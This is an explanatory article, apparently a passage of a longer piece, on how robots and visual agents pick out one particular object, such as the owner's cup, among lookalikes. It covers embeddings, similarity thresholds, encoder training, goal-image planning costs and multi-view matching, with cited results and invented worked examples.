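# How visual agents can be directed to one specific object

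## What does it mean to give an agent one particular object as its goal?

A visual agent is a robot, or a program steering a simulated one, that acts on what its cameras show. Suppose a person asks a robot for "my cup" while three cups stand on the table. The robot has to find the cups, work out which one the speaker means, and pick up only that one. All three belong to the category "cup", but each is a separate object, or instance, and the person wants one particular instance. The other two are same-category distractors, objects of the target's kind that the agent could mistake for it.

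Most visual systems handle categories of objects far better than particular objects. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to training data, in which personal requests are rare. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, therefore tends to treat "my cup" as "a cup". The distinction also affects how researchers score a task. In *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an agent receives a photograph of, say, a bed and must travel to that bed. Stopping beside another bed is a failure, although any bed in the house would count in the older category version of the task.

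### Two senses of "the same cup"

"The same cup" can mean a cup that looks just like this one, or this very cup. Philosophers call the first qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), two things are qualitatively identical if one exactly resembles the other, and numerically identical if they are one thing and not two. In looser use, qualitative identity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts poodles and Great Danes as qualitatively identical because they are both dogs. Members of a category are the same in this looser sense.

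An object can stay numerically the same while its qualities change. A cold pan can become hot, and a cup can lose its handle while its owner still considers it her cup. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the cup case without contradiction, since what remains after the break already existed as a part of the cup. A robot's designer can set aside that dispute and accept the owner's judgment. But David Lewis's account is close to what the software has to do. He holds that a lasting cup consists of short-lived stages, which belong to the same cup if they are suitably related. A camera similarly produces a series of separate images of the cup, which the software has to link.

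It is just as common for two distinct objects to look alike. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* considers two drink cans fresh from the factory and notes that even they may differ by an atom. That difference matters in metaphysics, but a robot's camera cannot detect it. If two factory-identical cups are on a table and one is the speaker's, a photograph of the speaker's cup fits both equally well. A sharper camera or a larger network will not help, because the photograph contains no information about which cup is which. The cups differ in their relations to other things, such as which one stood beside the kettle this morning and which one has just left the speaker's hand. So there is a fact about which cup is the speaker's, whether or not the agent can discover it.

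One question in *RevisitQA* (2026), a set of questions about short videos, is whether a football lying against the side net is the same ball that was earlier at the camera wearer's foot. The video shows several identical balls and no view connects the two sightings, so the correct answer is that it cannot be determined from the video. Two vision-language models (networks that take in images and text and produce text), Qwen3-VL-4B and LiveCC-7B, both answered that it was the same ball, although only resemblance supported that answer. This is a single question tested on two small models, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen.

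### Comparing appearances with numbers

Software compares appearances by turning them into lists of numbers. A neural network called an encoder takes an image, or a crop cut out around one object, and returns such a list, the embedding. Real embeddings are long: the face-recognition networks that Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* return 512 numbers per face. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

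cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, the product of their lengths, means that only direction affects the result. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

For example, suppose each embedding has only three numbers, and a stored photograph of the speaker's cup has the embedding (3, 4, 0). On the table, the speaker's cup, cup A, yields (4, 3, 0), while cup B yields (0, 4, 3) and cup C yields (0, 3, 4). All four embeddings have length √(9 + 16) = 5. The sums of products with the stored embedding are 24, 16 and 12 for cups A, B and C. Dividing each by 5 × 5 = 25 gives similarities of 0.96, 0.64 and 0.48, so cup A is the best match.

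If someone turns cup A so that its printed side faces away, its embedding might become (0, 5, 0). Its similarity would then drop to 0.80, although the cup itself is unchanged. A factory twin with its print facing the camera would score 0.96, higher than the real target.

How well the scores separate one cup from another depends on what the encoder learned. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Instance Detection from an Open-World Perspective*, found that general-purpose encoders are poorly tuned for telling individual objects apart. They retrained one so that it encoded images of the same instance more similarly and images of different instances less similarly.

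### From candidates to action

Systems that look for one object mostly follow the same steps. A detector proposes candidates by drawing a box or an outline around everything that might be the target. An encoder turns each candidate into an embedding, which the program compares with what it has stored about the target. The program then chooses a candidate or rejects them all, and the robot acts.

Shen and colleagues compute the similarity between every candidate and every stored photograph, pair them with a matching algorithm, and keep only the pairs that score above 0.4. Lee and colleagues collect candidates using the word "cup" from the instruction. They then match each of about five stored photographs to the candidate it resembles most and choose the candidate with the most matches, using average similarity to break ties.

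If the proposed box covers only half the cup, or includes much of the table, the encoder embeds the wrong thing, and the error carries through every later step. *From Local Matches to Global Masks* (Zhang, Allu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by skipping the proposal step. It matches small patches of the stored photographs to patches of the scene and builds the object's outline from the matching points. Other objects with similar textures also produce matching points, so the method needs an extra filter to remove them.

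The steps also repeat. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robots as cycling through seeing, thinking and acting. In its drone example, the object detector runs about thirty times a second. A robot that chose its cup again at that rate would have many chances to make an identity switch, an error in which a system transfers one object's identity to another. Lee and colleagues observed such switches when they repeated the choice on every frame. Their method chooses a cup once and then follows it through the video.

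### Choosing among candidates and judging one alone

Identification means choosing which of several visible candidates is the target. Verification means deciding whether a single candidate is the target when the target may be absent.

Identification only requires ranking the candidates. Cup A ranks first with a score of 0.96, and still does at 0.80 after somebody turns it, because B and C score only 0.64 and 0.48. If poor light lowered all the scores by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Verification judges a candidate without comparing it to others, so it needs an absolute threshold. If cup A is removed, B becomes the best match at 0.64. An agent that only identifies will fetch B, while an agent with a threshold of 0.7 will reject it. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would also reject the speaker's own cup whenever the print faced away.

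The standard definitions come from face recognition, where a system compares one new image with many stored people. A robot instead compares many objects in view with one stored object, but the same arithmetic applies. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, treat pure identification as a search with the threshold set at minus infinity, so that every top match passes. In the general case, called open-set identification, the right match must rank first and also reach the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that verification is the same task with a single stored identity. A household robot usually faces the open-set case, because the object it is looking for may be out of view, such as a cup in the dishwasher.

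Not every system allows for the target being absent. The method of Lee and colleagues sets no threshold on the match. If the detector finds no cups, the robot's controller receives the unaltered camera image, but if it finds any, the vote selects one of them, however poor the match. If the owner's cup were away and two others were on the table, the method would still direct the robot to one of those two. The benchmark scenes always contain the target, so the experiments do not test this case.

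A method can be good at picking out the right object and still be poor at detecting when that object isn't visible. *O-MaMa* (2025) matches objects between a head-worn camera and a camera elsewhere in the room. It picks the closest candidate, then uses that candidate's score to decide whether the object is visible at all. For matches from the head-worn view to the outside view, its outlines overlapped the true ones by 42.6 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the baseline. But its accuracy on visibility was 50.0 per cent, no better than a coin toss, while the baseline reached 66.3 per cent.

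A good threshold is hard to find because scores shift with image quality and the collection of stored identities. It also applies only to the encoder that produced the scores; the 0.4 that Shen and colleagues use would admit all three cups in the example above. Bhatta and colleagues replace the threshold with a check on rank. If other stored photographs of the top-ranked person also rank near the top, the match is probably real. In one of their trials with clear images, when a second photograph of that person ranked second, there was about an 85 per cent chance that the person being identified was in the collection. This check works when there are many other stored identities to rank against, but a robot with one stored cup has none. *MuViSeg* (2026), a method for matching object outlines between two views, instead trains the matcher with an explicit "no match" option.

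### Four sources of identity information

Reference images are photographs of the target that the agent receives in advance. Several photographs from different sides form a multi-view exemplar set. The owner can supply them in a minute, and they show details, such as a chip or a pattern, that a verbal description would probably leave out. They show how the object looked when it was photographed, but not where it has been since.

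A user can direct an agent to one particular object by giving its vision-language model a new word for that object, called a learned token. The model represents each word as a vector, or embedding. A program adds the new word and adjusts its embedding until it fits a few images of the object, usually leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The user can then include the word in an instruction. Zhang and colleagues also fit a small vector to each object, but they use it to help a network complete the object's outline, not as a word.

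Continuous tracking relies on objects moving along unbroken paths. Once the agent has marked the target in one video frame, a tracker finds it in the next using tracker memory, the stored features of the object from earlier frames. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), the path alone can be enough to track indistinguishable objects if each moves less than half the smallest gap between any two of them from one frame to the next. Many trackers, however, depend heavily on appearance. The failure analysis in *SAM3Dual* (2026), a tracker built for a video competition, describes targets that disappear and reappear some distance away near a lookalike, after which the memory attaches to the lookalike.

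An object's place and history matter most after the agent has lost track of it. Re-identification means recognising an individual object after it has been out of view. The robot in *REMIND* (2026) does this when it returns to a room after some minutes, combining the object's appearance with the identity of neighbouring objects. Anchoring means keeping a stored identity linked to the same physical object over time through its position, motion and history. *OCC4M* (2026), a memory for robot arms, gives each object its own entry and treats class as just one attribute, so it can store two blue cubes separately. A new sighting can join an existing entry of its class only if it lies within 12 centimetres of the predicted position. When an object disappears under a nearby cover, the memory links it to the cover and uses the cover's position as the object's.

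### Appearance change and distractors

With any method built on these sources, the agent must still find the target when it looks different and leave other objects of the same kind alone. Experimenters usually report a success rate, the share of trials in which the agent completes the task with the correct object. This rate depends on driving and grasping as well as recognition, so a low rate does not by itself show that the agent mistook another object for the target.

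An object can look different because the viewing conditions change, such as the angle, the lighting or whether something blocks part of the view (occlusion). Krantz and colleagues include such differences in their task. Their goal photographs are taken from heights between 0.8 and 1.5 metres, with fields of view from 60 to 120 degrees, while the agent's camera is at 1.31 metres and has a 58-degree field of view. More reference images can cover many of these differences. The object itself can also change, as when a cup loses its handle or gains a sticker. Earlier photographs don't show the changed cup, but an agent that watched the handle come off can still identify the cup because it tracked it continuously.

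A distractor that is similar to the target differs in some visible detail, which a closer look or a better encoder may find. If the camera can't resolve any difference, the distractor counts as identical, and only path, place and history can tell the two apart. This depends on distance, since two cups that differ by a chip on the rim look identical from across the room. Some objects are nearly identical to begin with. Krantz and colleagues mention toilets, which look so generic that only their surroundings identify them.

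When an agent relies on a similarity score, lowering the threshold to recognize the right object in more views also makes the agent more likely to accept lookalikes. If the speaker's cup scores 0.80 with its print turned away, the threshold must be 0.80 or lower for the agent to accept it, so a lookalike that scores 0.85 is accepted too.

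## Why can a visual goal lead an agent to the wrong object of the right kind?

Training pushes an encoder to give nearly the same embedding to images whose differences do not matter for the training task, a property called invariance. An agent needs some invariance to recognize a cup when the lighting changes. But if the encoder is also invariant to the print or chipped rim that distinguishes one cup from another, a photograph of "my cup" will match any similar cup, and the agent may go to the wrong one.

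The difficulty grows when the photograph shows a finished task, such as the cup standing on a shelf, and the robot plans movements to make its own view match the photograph. The cup fills only a small part of the picture, and the position of the robot's arm can affect the match more than which cup it is.

### What training teaches an encoder to ignore

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is trained on images paired with captions, so that each image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A caption such as "a white mug on a desk" fits many mugs. Some captions name individual things, such as famous buildings, but few identify a particular mug. Details that captions leave out do not help the network match images to text, so training does little to preserve them. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, a 2025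 paper on detecting forged images, describes CLIP's objective as favouring category-level correspondence over fine visual regularities.

The DINO family of encoders learns from images alone by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that is a running average of the student's earlier versions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the newest member of the family, took two large and eight small crops from each image and trained the network to give them matching outputs. It added a loss for reconstructing the embeddings of individual patches, the small squares into which the network divides an image, and another that spreads the embeddings of different images apart.

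This training makes the encoder invariant to framing and scale, while a mug's glaze or pattern remains useful because it appears in many crops of the same photograph. The training does not teach the encoder to group two different white mugs together. But two crops of one photograph never show the back of a mug whose front faces the camera, so the encoder is not directly trained to match an object's front with its back. The crops also share a background, so the embedding can encode the background along with the mug.

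A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes the visible part of an image and learns to predict the embeddings of the hidden part. Because it predicts embeddings and not pixels, it does not have to reproduce every detail. This can be a drawback when the goal is one specific object, because accidental details such as a chipped rim are often all that distinguishes one mug from another. The network cannot infer a chip on the hidden half of a rim from the visible half, so an embedding that records the chip is harder to predict than one that omits it.

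These arguments explain what each kind of training rewards, but researchers have to measure how much identity information a trained encoder retains.

### Where category and instance performance diverge

Siméoni and colleagues tested the same encoders on both categories and instances. To test categories, they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To test instances, they ranked the images in a database by cosine similarity to a query image, with no further training, and checked whether images of the same building, artwork or street view came first. The table gives accuracy for ImageNet and average precision for the instance tests, both as percentages. Average precision rises as correct matches move up the ranking.

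| Encoder | Training | ImageNet categories | Oxford landmarks (hard) | Met Museum artworks | Amsterdam street views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | self-distillation | 88.4 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 87.3 | 58.2 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | image and text | 89.1 | 25.1 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| PEcore | image and text | 89.3 | 32.7 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | image and text | 87.9 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

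The category scores are within two points of one another, while the artwork scores range from 0.5 to 55.4. Someone choosing an encoder by ImageNet accuracy would pick PEcore, which is far worse than DINOv3 at finding a particular artwork.

Some of DINOv3's advantage at recognising specific instances may come from its training images rather than its training objective. In a shorter experiment, Siméoni and colleagues kept the method but replaced raw web images with their curated mixture. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.8 to 87.2 per cent, while retrieval of Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 to 85.9.

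Landmarks and paintings are also easier to tell apart than mugs. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could find images of 1,000 particular objects from many domains among 100 million other images. Models specialised for landmarks or products did well in their own domain but failed on this collection, and even the best methods left much room for improvement.

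The streets of Wrocław, Poland, have several hundred small bronze dwarves, many in matching series, which makes them a closer approximation to a shelf of similar mugs. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) collected 1,691 photographs of 306 of the statues and searched for each photograph's best match among the others. DINOv3 ranked the right statue first for 94.4 per cent of photographs, DINOv2 for 93.1 and a small CLIP model for 82.9. SigLIP 2, which learns from text but also uses self-supervised losses, reached 91.2. A network trained only on category labels reached 89.4, so training for categories does not erase all the detail that distinguishes individuals.

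I-JEPA, the image version of the predictive architecture, scored just 55.6 per cent. It has no ready-made embedding for a whole image, so Kargın averaged its patch embeddings, and earlier work had found that features from this type of training perform poorly when averaged. The low score is therefore weaker evidence against I-JEPA than it seems. A fairer test would compare the patches separately or retrain a small part of the network.

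The scores fell when Kargın withheld every reference photograph taken by the same photographer as the query. On the queries that still had a correct match, DINOv3 got 85.2 per cent right and CLIP 54.1. Part of the drop came from having fewer reference photographs. Rejecting unknown statues was harder still. With the threshold set to accept 90 per cent of known statues, the system accepted 21.6 per cent of unknown ones using DINOv3 and 67.4 per cent using CLIP. Judging each match by its lead over the second-best statue, instead of by its score alone, cut DINOv3's false acceptances to 7.7 per cent but CLIP's only to 59.1.

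Even these results may overstate how well the encoders distinguish individual objects. A statue stays in its street, so the paving and walls behind it can help identify it. The background is less help with a mug, which moves from the kitchen to the desk.

An encoder can handle changes of viewpoint and still confuse two objects of the same kind. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, used photographs of objects taken from angles up to 90 degrees apart. They stored patch embeddings from some angles with category labels, then labelled each patch of a new view by its 30 nearest stored neighbours. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 1 for a perfect match. Between the easiest setting, with stored views from four angles, and the hardest, with only one, DINOv3's score fell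 from 0.809 to 0.773 and CLIP's from 0.755 to 0.701.

Both encoders kept more than nine tenths of their score, which is encouraging for an agent that approaches a sofa from the side. But the labels cover 15 categories, such as sofa, toilet and toy cow, so matching a patch of one sofa to a patch of another counts as correct. The experiment therefore shows that the encoders can recognise a sofa from a different angle, but not whether they can recognise it as the same sofa. SigLIP 2 scored far below CLIP here, at 0.481 in the hardest setting, although it beat CLIP at recognising individual dwarves. The two studies used different image sizes and different parts of the encoder's output, so this reversal only suggests that the two abilities are distinct.

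### Planning toward a picture

A goal image shows how the scene should look when the robot has finished. To use one, the robot needs a world model, a network that predicts how a scene, or its embedding, will change after an action. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the embedding at the end of each. The planner compares these predictions with the goal embedding, improves the best sequences over several rounds, and chooses the one whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal embedding. The robot carries out only the first action in that sequence, then takes a new image and plans again.

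In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) report that the default search for one small world model tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined attempts per plan. They replaced the search with a network that takes the current embedding, the goal embedding and the number of steps left, and returns an action directly. The network ran over a hundred times faster and usually succeeded at least as often. But it still receives the goal only as an embedding, so if the encoder has removed the difference between two mugs, the network cannot recover it.

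"Closest" needs a definition. Mylonas and Spyropoulos use an I-JEPA encoder that divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, 256 in all, and represents each patch by 1,280 numbers. Their basic cost is the mean squared error between the predicted embedding *z* and the goal embedding *g*:

cost(*z*, *g*) = (1 / (256 × 1,280)) × Σ (*z*ᵢⱼ − *g*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *i* indexes the patches and *j* the numbers in each patch. The formula subtracts each number in the goal from its counterpart in the prediction, squares the differences and averages the 327,680 results. Every patch counts equally, whether it shows the mug, the arm or bare wall.

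### An invented example with two mugs

Suppose a goal image shows the owner's mug on a shelf with the robot's arm drawn back. A second mug of similar shape stands nearby. The invented figures below give each patch's squared difference from the goal, averaged over the patch's 1,280 numbers. The total cost is the sum over all patches divided by 256.

In one imagined outcome, the wrong mug stands in the right place and the arm is where it should be. Only the 4 patches that show the mug differ from the goal, by 0.2 each:

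4 × 0.2 / 256 ≈ 0.003

In another, the right mug stands in the right place but the arm still reaches across the picture. Now 12 patches differ, by 0.5 each:

12 × 0.5 / 256 ≈ 0.023

The planner selects the wrong mug because its cost is less than a seventh of the other mug's. The encoder in this example does register the difference between the mugs, but the difference affects few patches and is small in each. The ranking would change only if the wrong mug differed from the goal by more than 1.5 in each of its 4 patches, over seven times the current difference. If the encoder did not represent the mug's print at all, the wrong mug would match the goal perfectly and have zero cost.

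A sequence that puts the right mug on the shelf and then withdraws the arm would have a cost of zero, lower than both. But the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead and tries only some of the possible sequences. If the wrong mug is nearer, the robot may have enough steps to shelve that one and withdraw its arm, but not enough to do the same with the right one. Once the wrong mug is on the shelf, taking it down would uncover the wall behind it and bring the arm back into view. Both changes raise the cost before it can fall, so the robot may leave the wrong mug there.

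### What a learned cost repairs

Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied the same kind of problem with a single object. In their simulated DotWall task, a ball must reach a goal in a room divided by a wall with one doorway. A ball just across the wall from the goal looks nearly in place, although it still has a long way to travel. When the planner used the plain cost function, the ball reached the goal in 54 per cent of trials, but in only 6 of the 25 that began on the opposite side of the wall.

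Their remedy leaves the encoder and the world model unchanged and adds a small network, the adapter, which transforms the embeddings just before they are compared. To train it, they first run the planner from starting points near the goal, where the plain cost is usually reliable. Later images on a successful route should generally be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give the later image in each pair a lower cost by at least a set margin. They then gradually move the starting points farther from the goal. Failed attempts provide more pairs, ranked by how close they came to successful routes.

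The success rate rose to 98 per cent in DotWall, and from 82 to 96 per cent in a simulated U-shaped maze. The adapter still helped in rooms where the wall and doorway had moved: the learned cost ranked pairs of positions in order of their true travel distance 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for the plain cost.

The learned cost is a better measure of how far the task has progressed. But each task has only one ball, so nothing in the training rewards the adapter for strengthening the features that distinguish two mugs. The ranking method could in principle teach this distinction if a designer added pairs in which the worse image shows the wrong mug in place and the better image shows the right mug still on its way. Someone, or some other system, would have to label which mug is which.

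### The missing test with substitutes

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) used goal images to plan the actions of real robot arms in two laboratories. To move an object, the robot received three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. Averaged over both laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and completed the whole move in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 65 per cent with the box. The trials included cluttered scenes, but the results don't measure whether the robot could choose between two cups.

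Later studies have similar gaps. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports a model that plans from one final image, with success rates of 50 per cent for grasping, 24 for lifting and 10 for moving an object to a target position. At such rates, movement errors would obscure mistakes about which object to act on, even if a second object of the same kind were present. The simulated benchmark in *Slot-JEPA* (2026) comes closer to testing for such mistakes. It repeats its picking, rotating and placing tasks with a block added as a distractor and with a distractor in a shifted position. However, the added block is the same kind of object as the target only when the target is also a block. Nguyen and colleagues' tasks involve moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped piece and handling a cube.

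None of these success rates measures how often a planner takes the pictured object when another of its kind is within reach. The risk in the two-mug example follows from the cost formula, but how often a real robot would take the wrong mug is unknown. Researchers could measure this by running the same task with and without a second mug. A similar comparison already exists for navigation.

### Would patches, masks or poses solve the problem?

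One reply is that the damage comes from compressing a whole image into one embedding, and that patch embeddings keep the detail that pooling loses. In support, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues found that local descriptors, which represent small regions, still improve retrieval considerably when the background is cluttered. Kargın also rechecked the ten top-ranked statues by matching local details between photographs, which raised accuracy with DINOv2 from 81.8 to 85.5 per cent on queries from unfamiliar photographers.

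Dividing an image into patches does not automatically separate objects of the same kind. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examined images containing several animals, people or vehicles of the same category. It grouped patches by their final embeddings and scored the groups against the true objects, with 1 as perfect and 0 as chance. The score was only 0.289, because patches from different individuals tended to merge. Grouping them by a signal inside the network's attention mechanism, which determines where each patch draws information from, raised the score to 0.615. The network therefore computes some information about individuals that is hard to use from the final embeddings.

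That internal signal would not by itself pick out the owner's mug. When the researchers pasted identical copies of one zebra into a picture, patches in each copy drew information from a different region, and when they moved a copy, its region moved too. The signal separates two objects within a picture by where they are, but doesn't show which of them appears in an earlier picture.

More detailed patches also don't change how the planner weighs them. The cost in the two-mug example already compares all 256 patches one by one, and the mug accounts for 4 of them. Each patch is compared only with the patch at the same position in the goal. The right mug, placed one patch too far left or with its handle turned, can therefore have a higher cost than a wrong mug in the right pose.

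The designer could instead outline the target with an object mask and compute the cost over that region alone. In the two-mug example, a mask around the mug's place on the shelf excludes the arm. The right mug then has a cost of 0 and the wrong one 0.2, so the planner chooses correctly. This fails while the right mug is still on the table, because the masked region then shows bare wall. The wall might differ from the goal by 0.9 per patch, so the wrong mug, at 0.2, is again the better match. To avoid this, the cost has to measure what happens to the owner's mug, and the mask has to follow that mug through the current images, which is possible only if the system has already identified it.

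A target pose, which gives an object's intended position and orientation in space, replaces the goal image. Engineers traditionally use poses to specify where a robot should put something. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, trained a module that takes the embedding of the current scene and a target pose for the relevant object and produces a goal embedding. The planner works toward that embedding as before. The owner can ask for any position without first staging and photographing it, but the module needs training data labelled with object poses.

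Their world models also replace the camera image with a point cloud, a set of measured positions on the surfaces in a scene. In simulation, point clouds worked about as well as images on some tasks and worse on others. With one design, the success rate for handling a cube was 83.4 per cent with point clouds against 80.2 with images, but for pushing the T-shaped piece it was 70.8 against 94.2. The point clouds contain positions but no colours, so two mugs of the same shape with different prints look the same in them.

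A target pose specifies where a mug should go, so the planner can no longer make up for a mismatch in the mug's identity with a closer match in the arm's position. But the pose doesn't specify which mug to move. Another part of the system has to choose the mug first, for example by comparing each mug on the table with several photographs of the owner's mug.

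## How well do several photographs identify an object?

A mug with a print on the front looks plain from behind, so a photograph of the front matches a rear view badly, perhaps no better than it matches somebody else's plain mug. A multi-view exemplar set gives the agent photographs of several sides, so it can compare a rear view with a rear view. The agent then has several similarity scores for each candidate and must turn them into one decision.

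### From photographs to a match

*A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple form of the method that needs no training on the target objects. The team photographed each object from 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, with the camera looking down at 45 degrees. A printed QR code under the object let software work out the camera's position. They then cut the object out of each photograph, which removed the code and the tabletop, and passed the cut-outs through the DINOv2 encoder to get one embedding per view.

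To search a new image, the program first finds candidates with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects without naming them. SAM returns three outlines for each point it examines, because a point on a bottle cap may belong to the cap or to the whole bottle. The program crops a square around each outline, blanks out the background and computes the crop's embedding. It then measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 24 stored ones, keeps the highest value as the candidate's score, and discards candidates that score below a threshold.

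An agent looking for several objects also has to decide which candidate is which object. A greedy rule accepts the highest-scoring pair of candidate and object, sets that candidate aside and repeats. Stable matching instead gives each object at most one candidate, and leaves no candidate and object that would both score higher with each other than with their current partners. It did slightly better in the tests, and it suits personal belongings because the owner's mug can be in only one place. If two similar mugs are in view, the program won't label both as the owner's, but it can still pick the wrong one.

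### Frozen features against trained detectors

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 100 objects, including sauces, snacks, stationery, toiletries and dolls, in photographs of 14 indoor scenes. They scored its detections by average precision, where 100 is perfect. A detection counts as correct if it names the right object and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They averaged the score over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

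The established alternative, cut-paste-learn, trains an ordinary object detector on artificial pictures. A program cuts the objects out of their photographs and pastes 25 to 35 of them onto a background image, so the location of each one is known. The detector treats each object as its own category. The table compares two such detectors with the frozen encoder. One of these detectors is called DINO but is unrelated to the encoder family of that name. The last row shows a later refinement of the frozen-encoder method called NIDS-Net, which Lu, Jaykumar P and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adapting Pre-Trained Vision Models for Novel Instance Detection and Segmentation*.

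| Method | All images | Sparse scenes | Cluttered scenes | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained on pasted images | 19.5 | 23.8 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| DINO detector, trained on pasted images | 28.0 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 11.5 |
| SAM with frozen DINOv2 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| NIDS-Net | 63.9 | 72.7 | 43.4 | 18.1 |

The frozen encoder beat both trained detectors even though it had not been trained on these objects. More artificial pictures did not help the detectors. Faster R-CNN scored 19.9 after training on 5,000 of them and 18.4 after training on 30,000. Shen and colleagues suspect that pasted scenes differ too much from real ones. The frozen method was much slower, taking 14.7 seconds per image compared with 0.004 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

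Many errors happen before the program compares anything. Average recall, which measures how well the boxes cover the true objects regardless of whether the names are right, was 72.0 in sparse scenes but only 43.5 in cluttered ones. The amount of detail in the crops also matters, and enlarging those given to DINOv2 from 112 to 448 pixels on a side raised average precision from 26.5 to 41.6.

These scores depend as much on finding an object as on telling it from its lookalikes. A bottle of sauce and a doll are easy to tell apart once the program has outlined them, and average precision doesn't distinguish an object the program missed from one it confused with a neighbour.

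### Three ways to combine the views

The program above keeps the highest of its 24 similarities, but there are other ways to combine them, and the choice can change which object the agent picks. Suppose an agent has three reference images and two candidates, A and B, with these similarities:

| Candidate | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Votes | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
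| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Under voting, each reference counts as one vote for the candidate it resembles most. A gets the first two votes and B gets the third, so voting selects A. Using the maximum similarity also selects A, but using the mean selects B.

The right answer depends on what the reference photographs show. If the first two show the front of the mug and the third shows the back, a candidate whose front faces the camera should match the third one badly. A's score of 0.40 is then no evidence about its identity, and using the maximum correctly excludes it. The mean would do even worse with 24 photographs taken all the way round the mug, because most of them show sides that the robot can't see at that moment.

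Now suppose that all three references show the front, and only the third is sharp enough to show a chip on the rim. A's low score is then good evidence that A is a different mug, and the mean includes it. The mean therefore suits references taken from roughly the view the robot will have.

Another weakness of the maximum is that an extra reference photograph can raise a candidate's score but never lower it, whether the candidate is the target or a lookalike. A threshold that works with three photographs may therefore be too low with 24.

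Voting uses only the order of the candidates within each reference photograph. This helps when one photograph is so dark that every candidate scores low against it, because that photograph still counts as a full vote. But voting also ignores the margins, so A wins overall even though it wins two votes by only 0.05 and 0.04 and loses the third by 0.30. And if only one mug is in view, it receives every vote, so voting can't verify that it is the right mug without a separate threshold, which Lee and colleagues' robot controller lacks.

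A compromise is to average only the best few scores. Averaging the best two gives A 0.79 and B 0.745, so A again scores higher. Lu and colleagues compared this rule with the maximum on seven sets of test images, many of them cluttered, and neither was always better. With DINOv2's own summary embedding of each crop, averaging the best scores gave an average precision of 45.2, against 43.0 for the maximum. When they instead averaged the patch embeddings inside the object's outline, the maximum did better, by 44.8 to 43.4, so a designer has to test the rule together with the embedding.

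### Whole objects, local parts and a three-dimensional template

An embedding of the whole object is quick to compare, but it must represent a small print or chip in the same list of numbers as everything else about the object. Local methods compare parts of the object instead. For example, a keypoint matcher finds distinctive points in both pictures, such as the corner of a letter on a label, and counts how many pairs of points fit a single change of viewpoint. This works well on a printed box but less well on a plain mug, which has few distinctive points.

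Patches can be compared without any such geometry. In one version of NIDS-Net, the program takes the reference image most similar to the candidate and finds, for each patch of the candidate, the most similar patch in that reference:

patch score = (1 / *N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*c*ⱼ, *r*ᵢ)

Here *c*ⱼ is the embedding of one of the candidate's *N* patches, and *r*ᵢ is the embedding of a patch in the reference. The program averages this patch score with the whole-object score to separate objects of the same kind that look different. Over the seven sets of images, adding the patch score raised average precision only from 47.5 to 48.6.

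Both kinds of comparison still work between flat pictures, so they need a reference that shows roughly the same side as the candidate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxDet*, tried to remove this requirement by building one three-dimensional template from all the views. Their network turns the features of each photograph into a block of voxels, small cubes that each hold a list of numbers. The program knows how the camera turned between photographs, so it can rotate every block into the orientation of the first and then average them:

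template = (1 / *M*) × Σᵢ *f*(rotate(*V*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ⁻¹))

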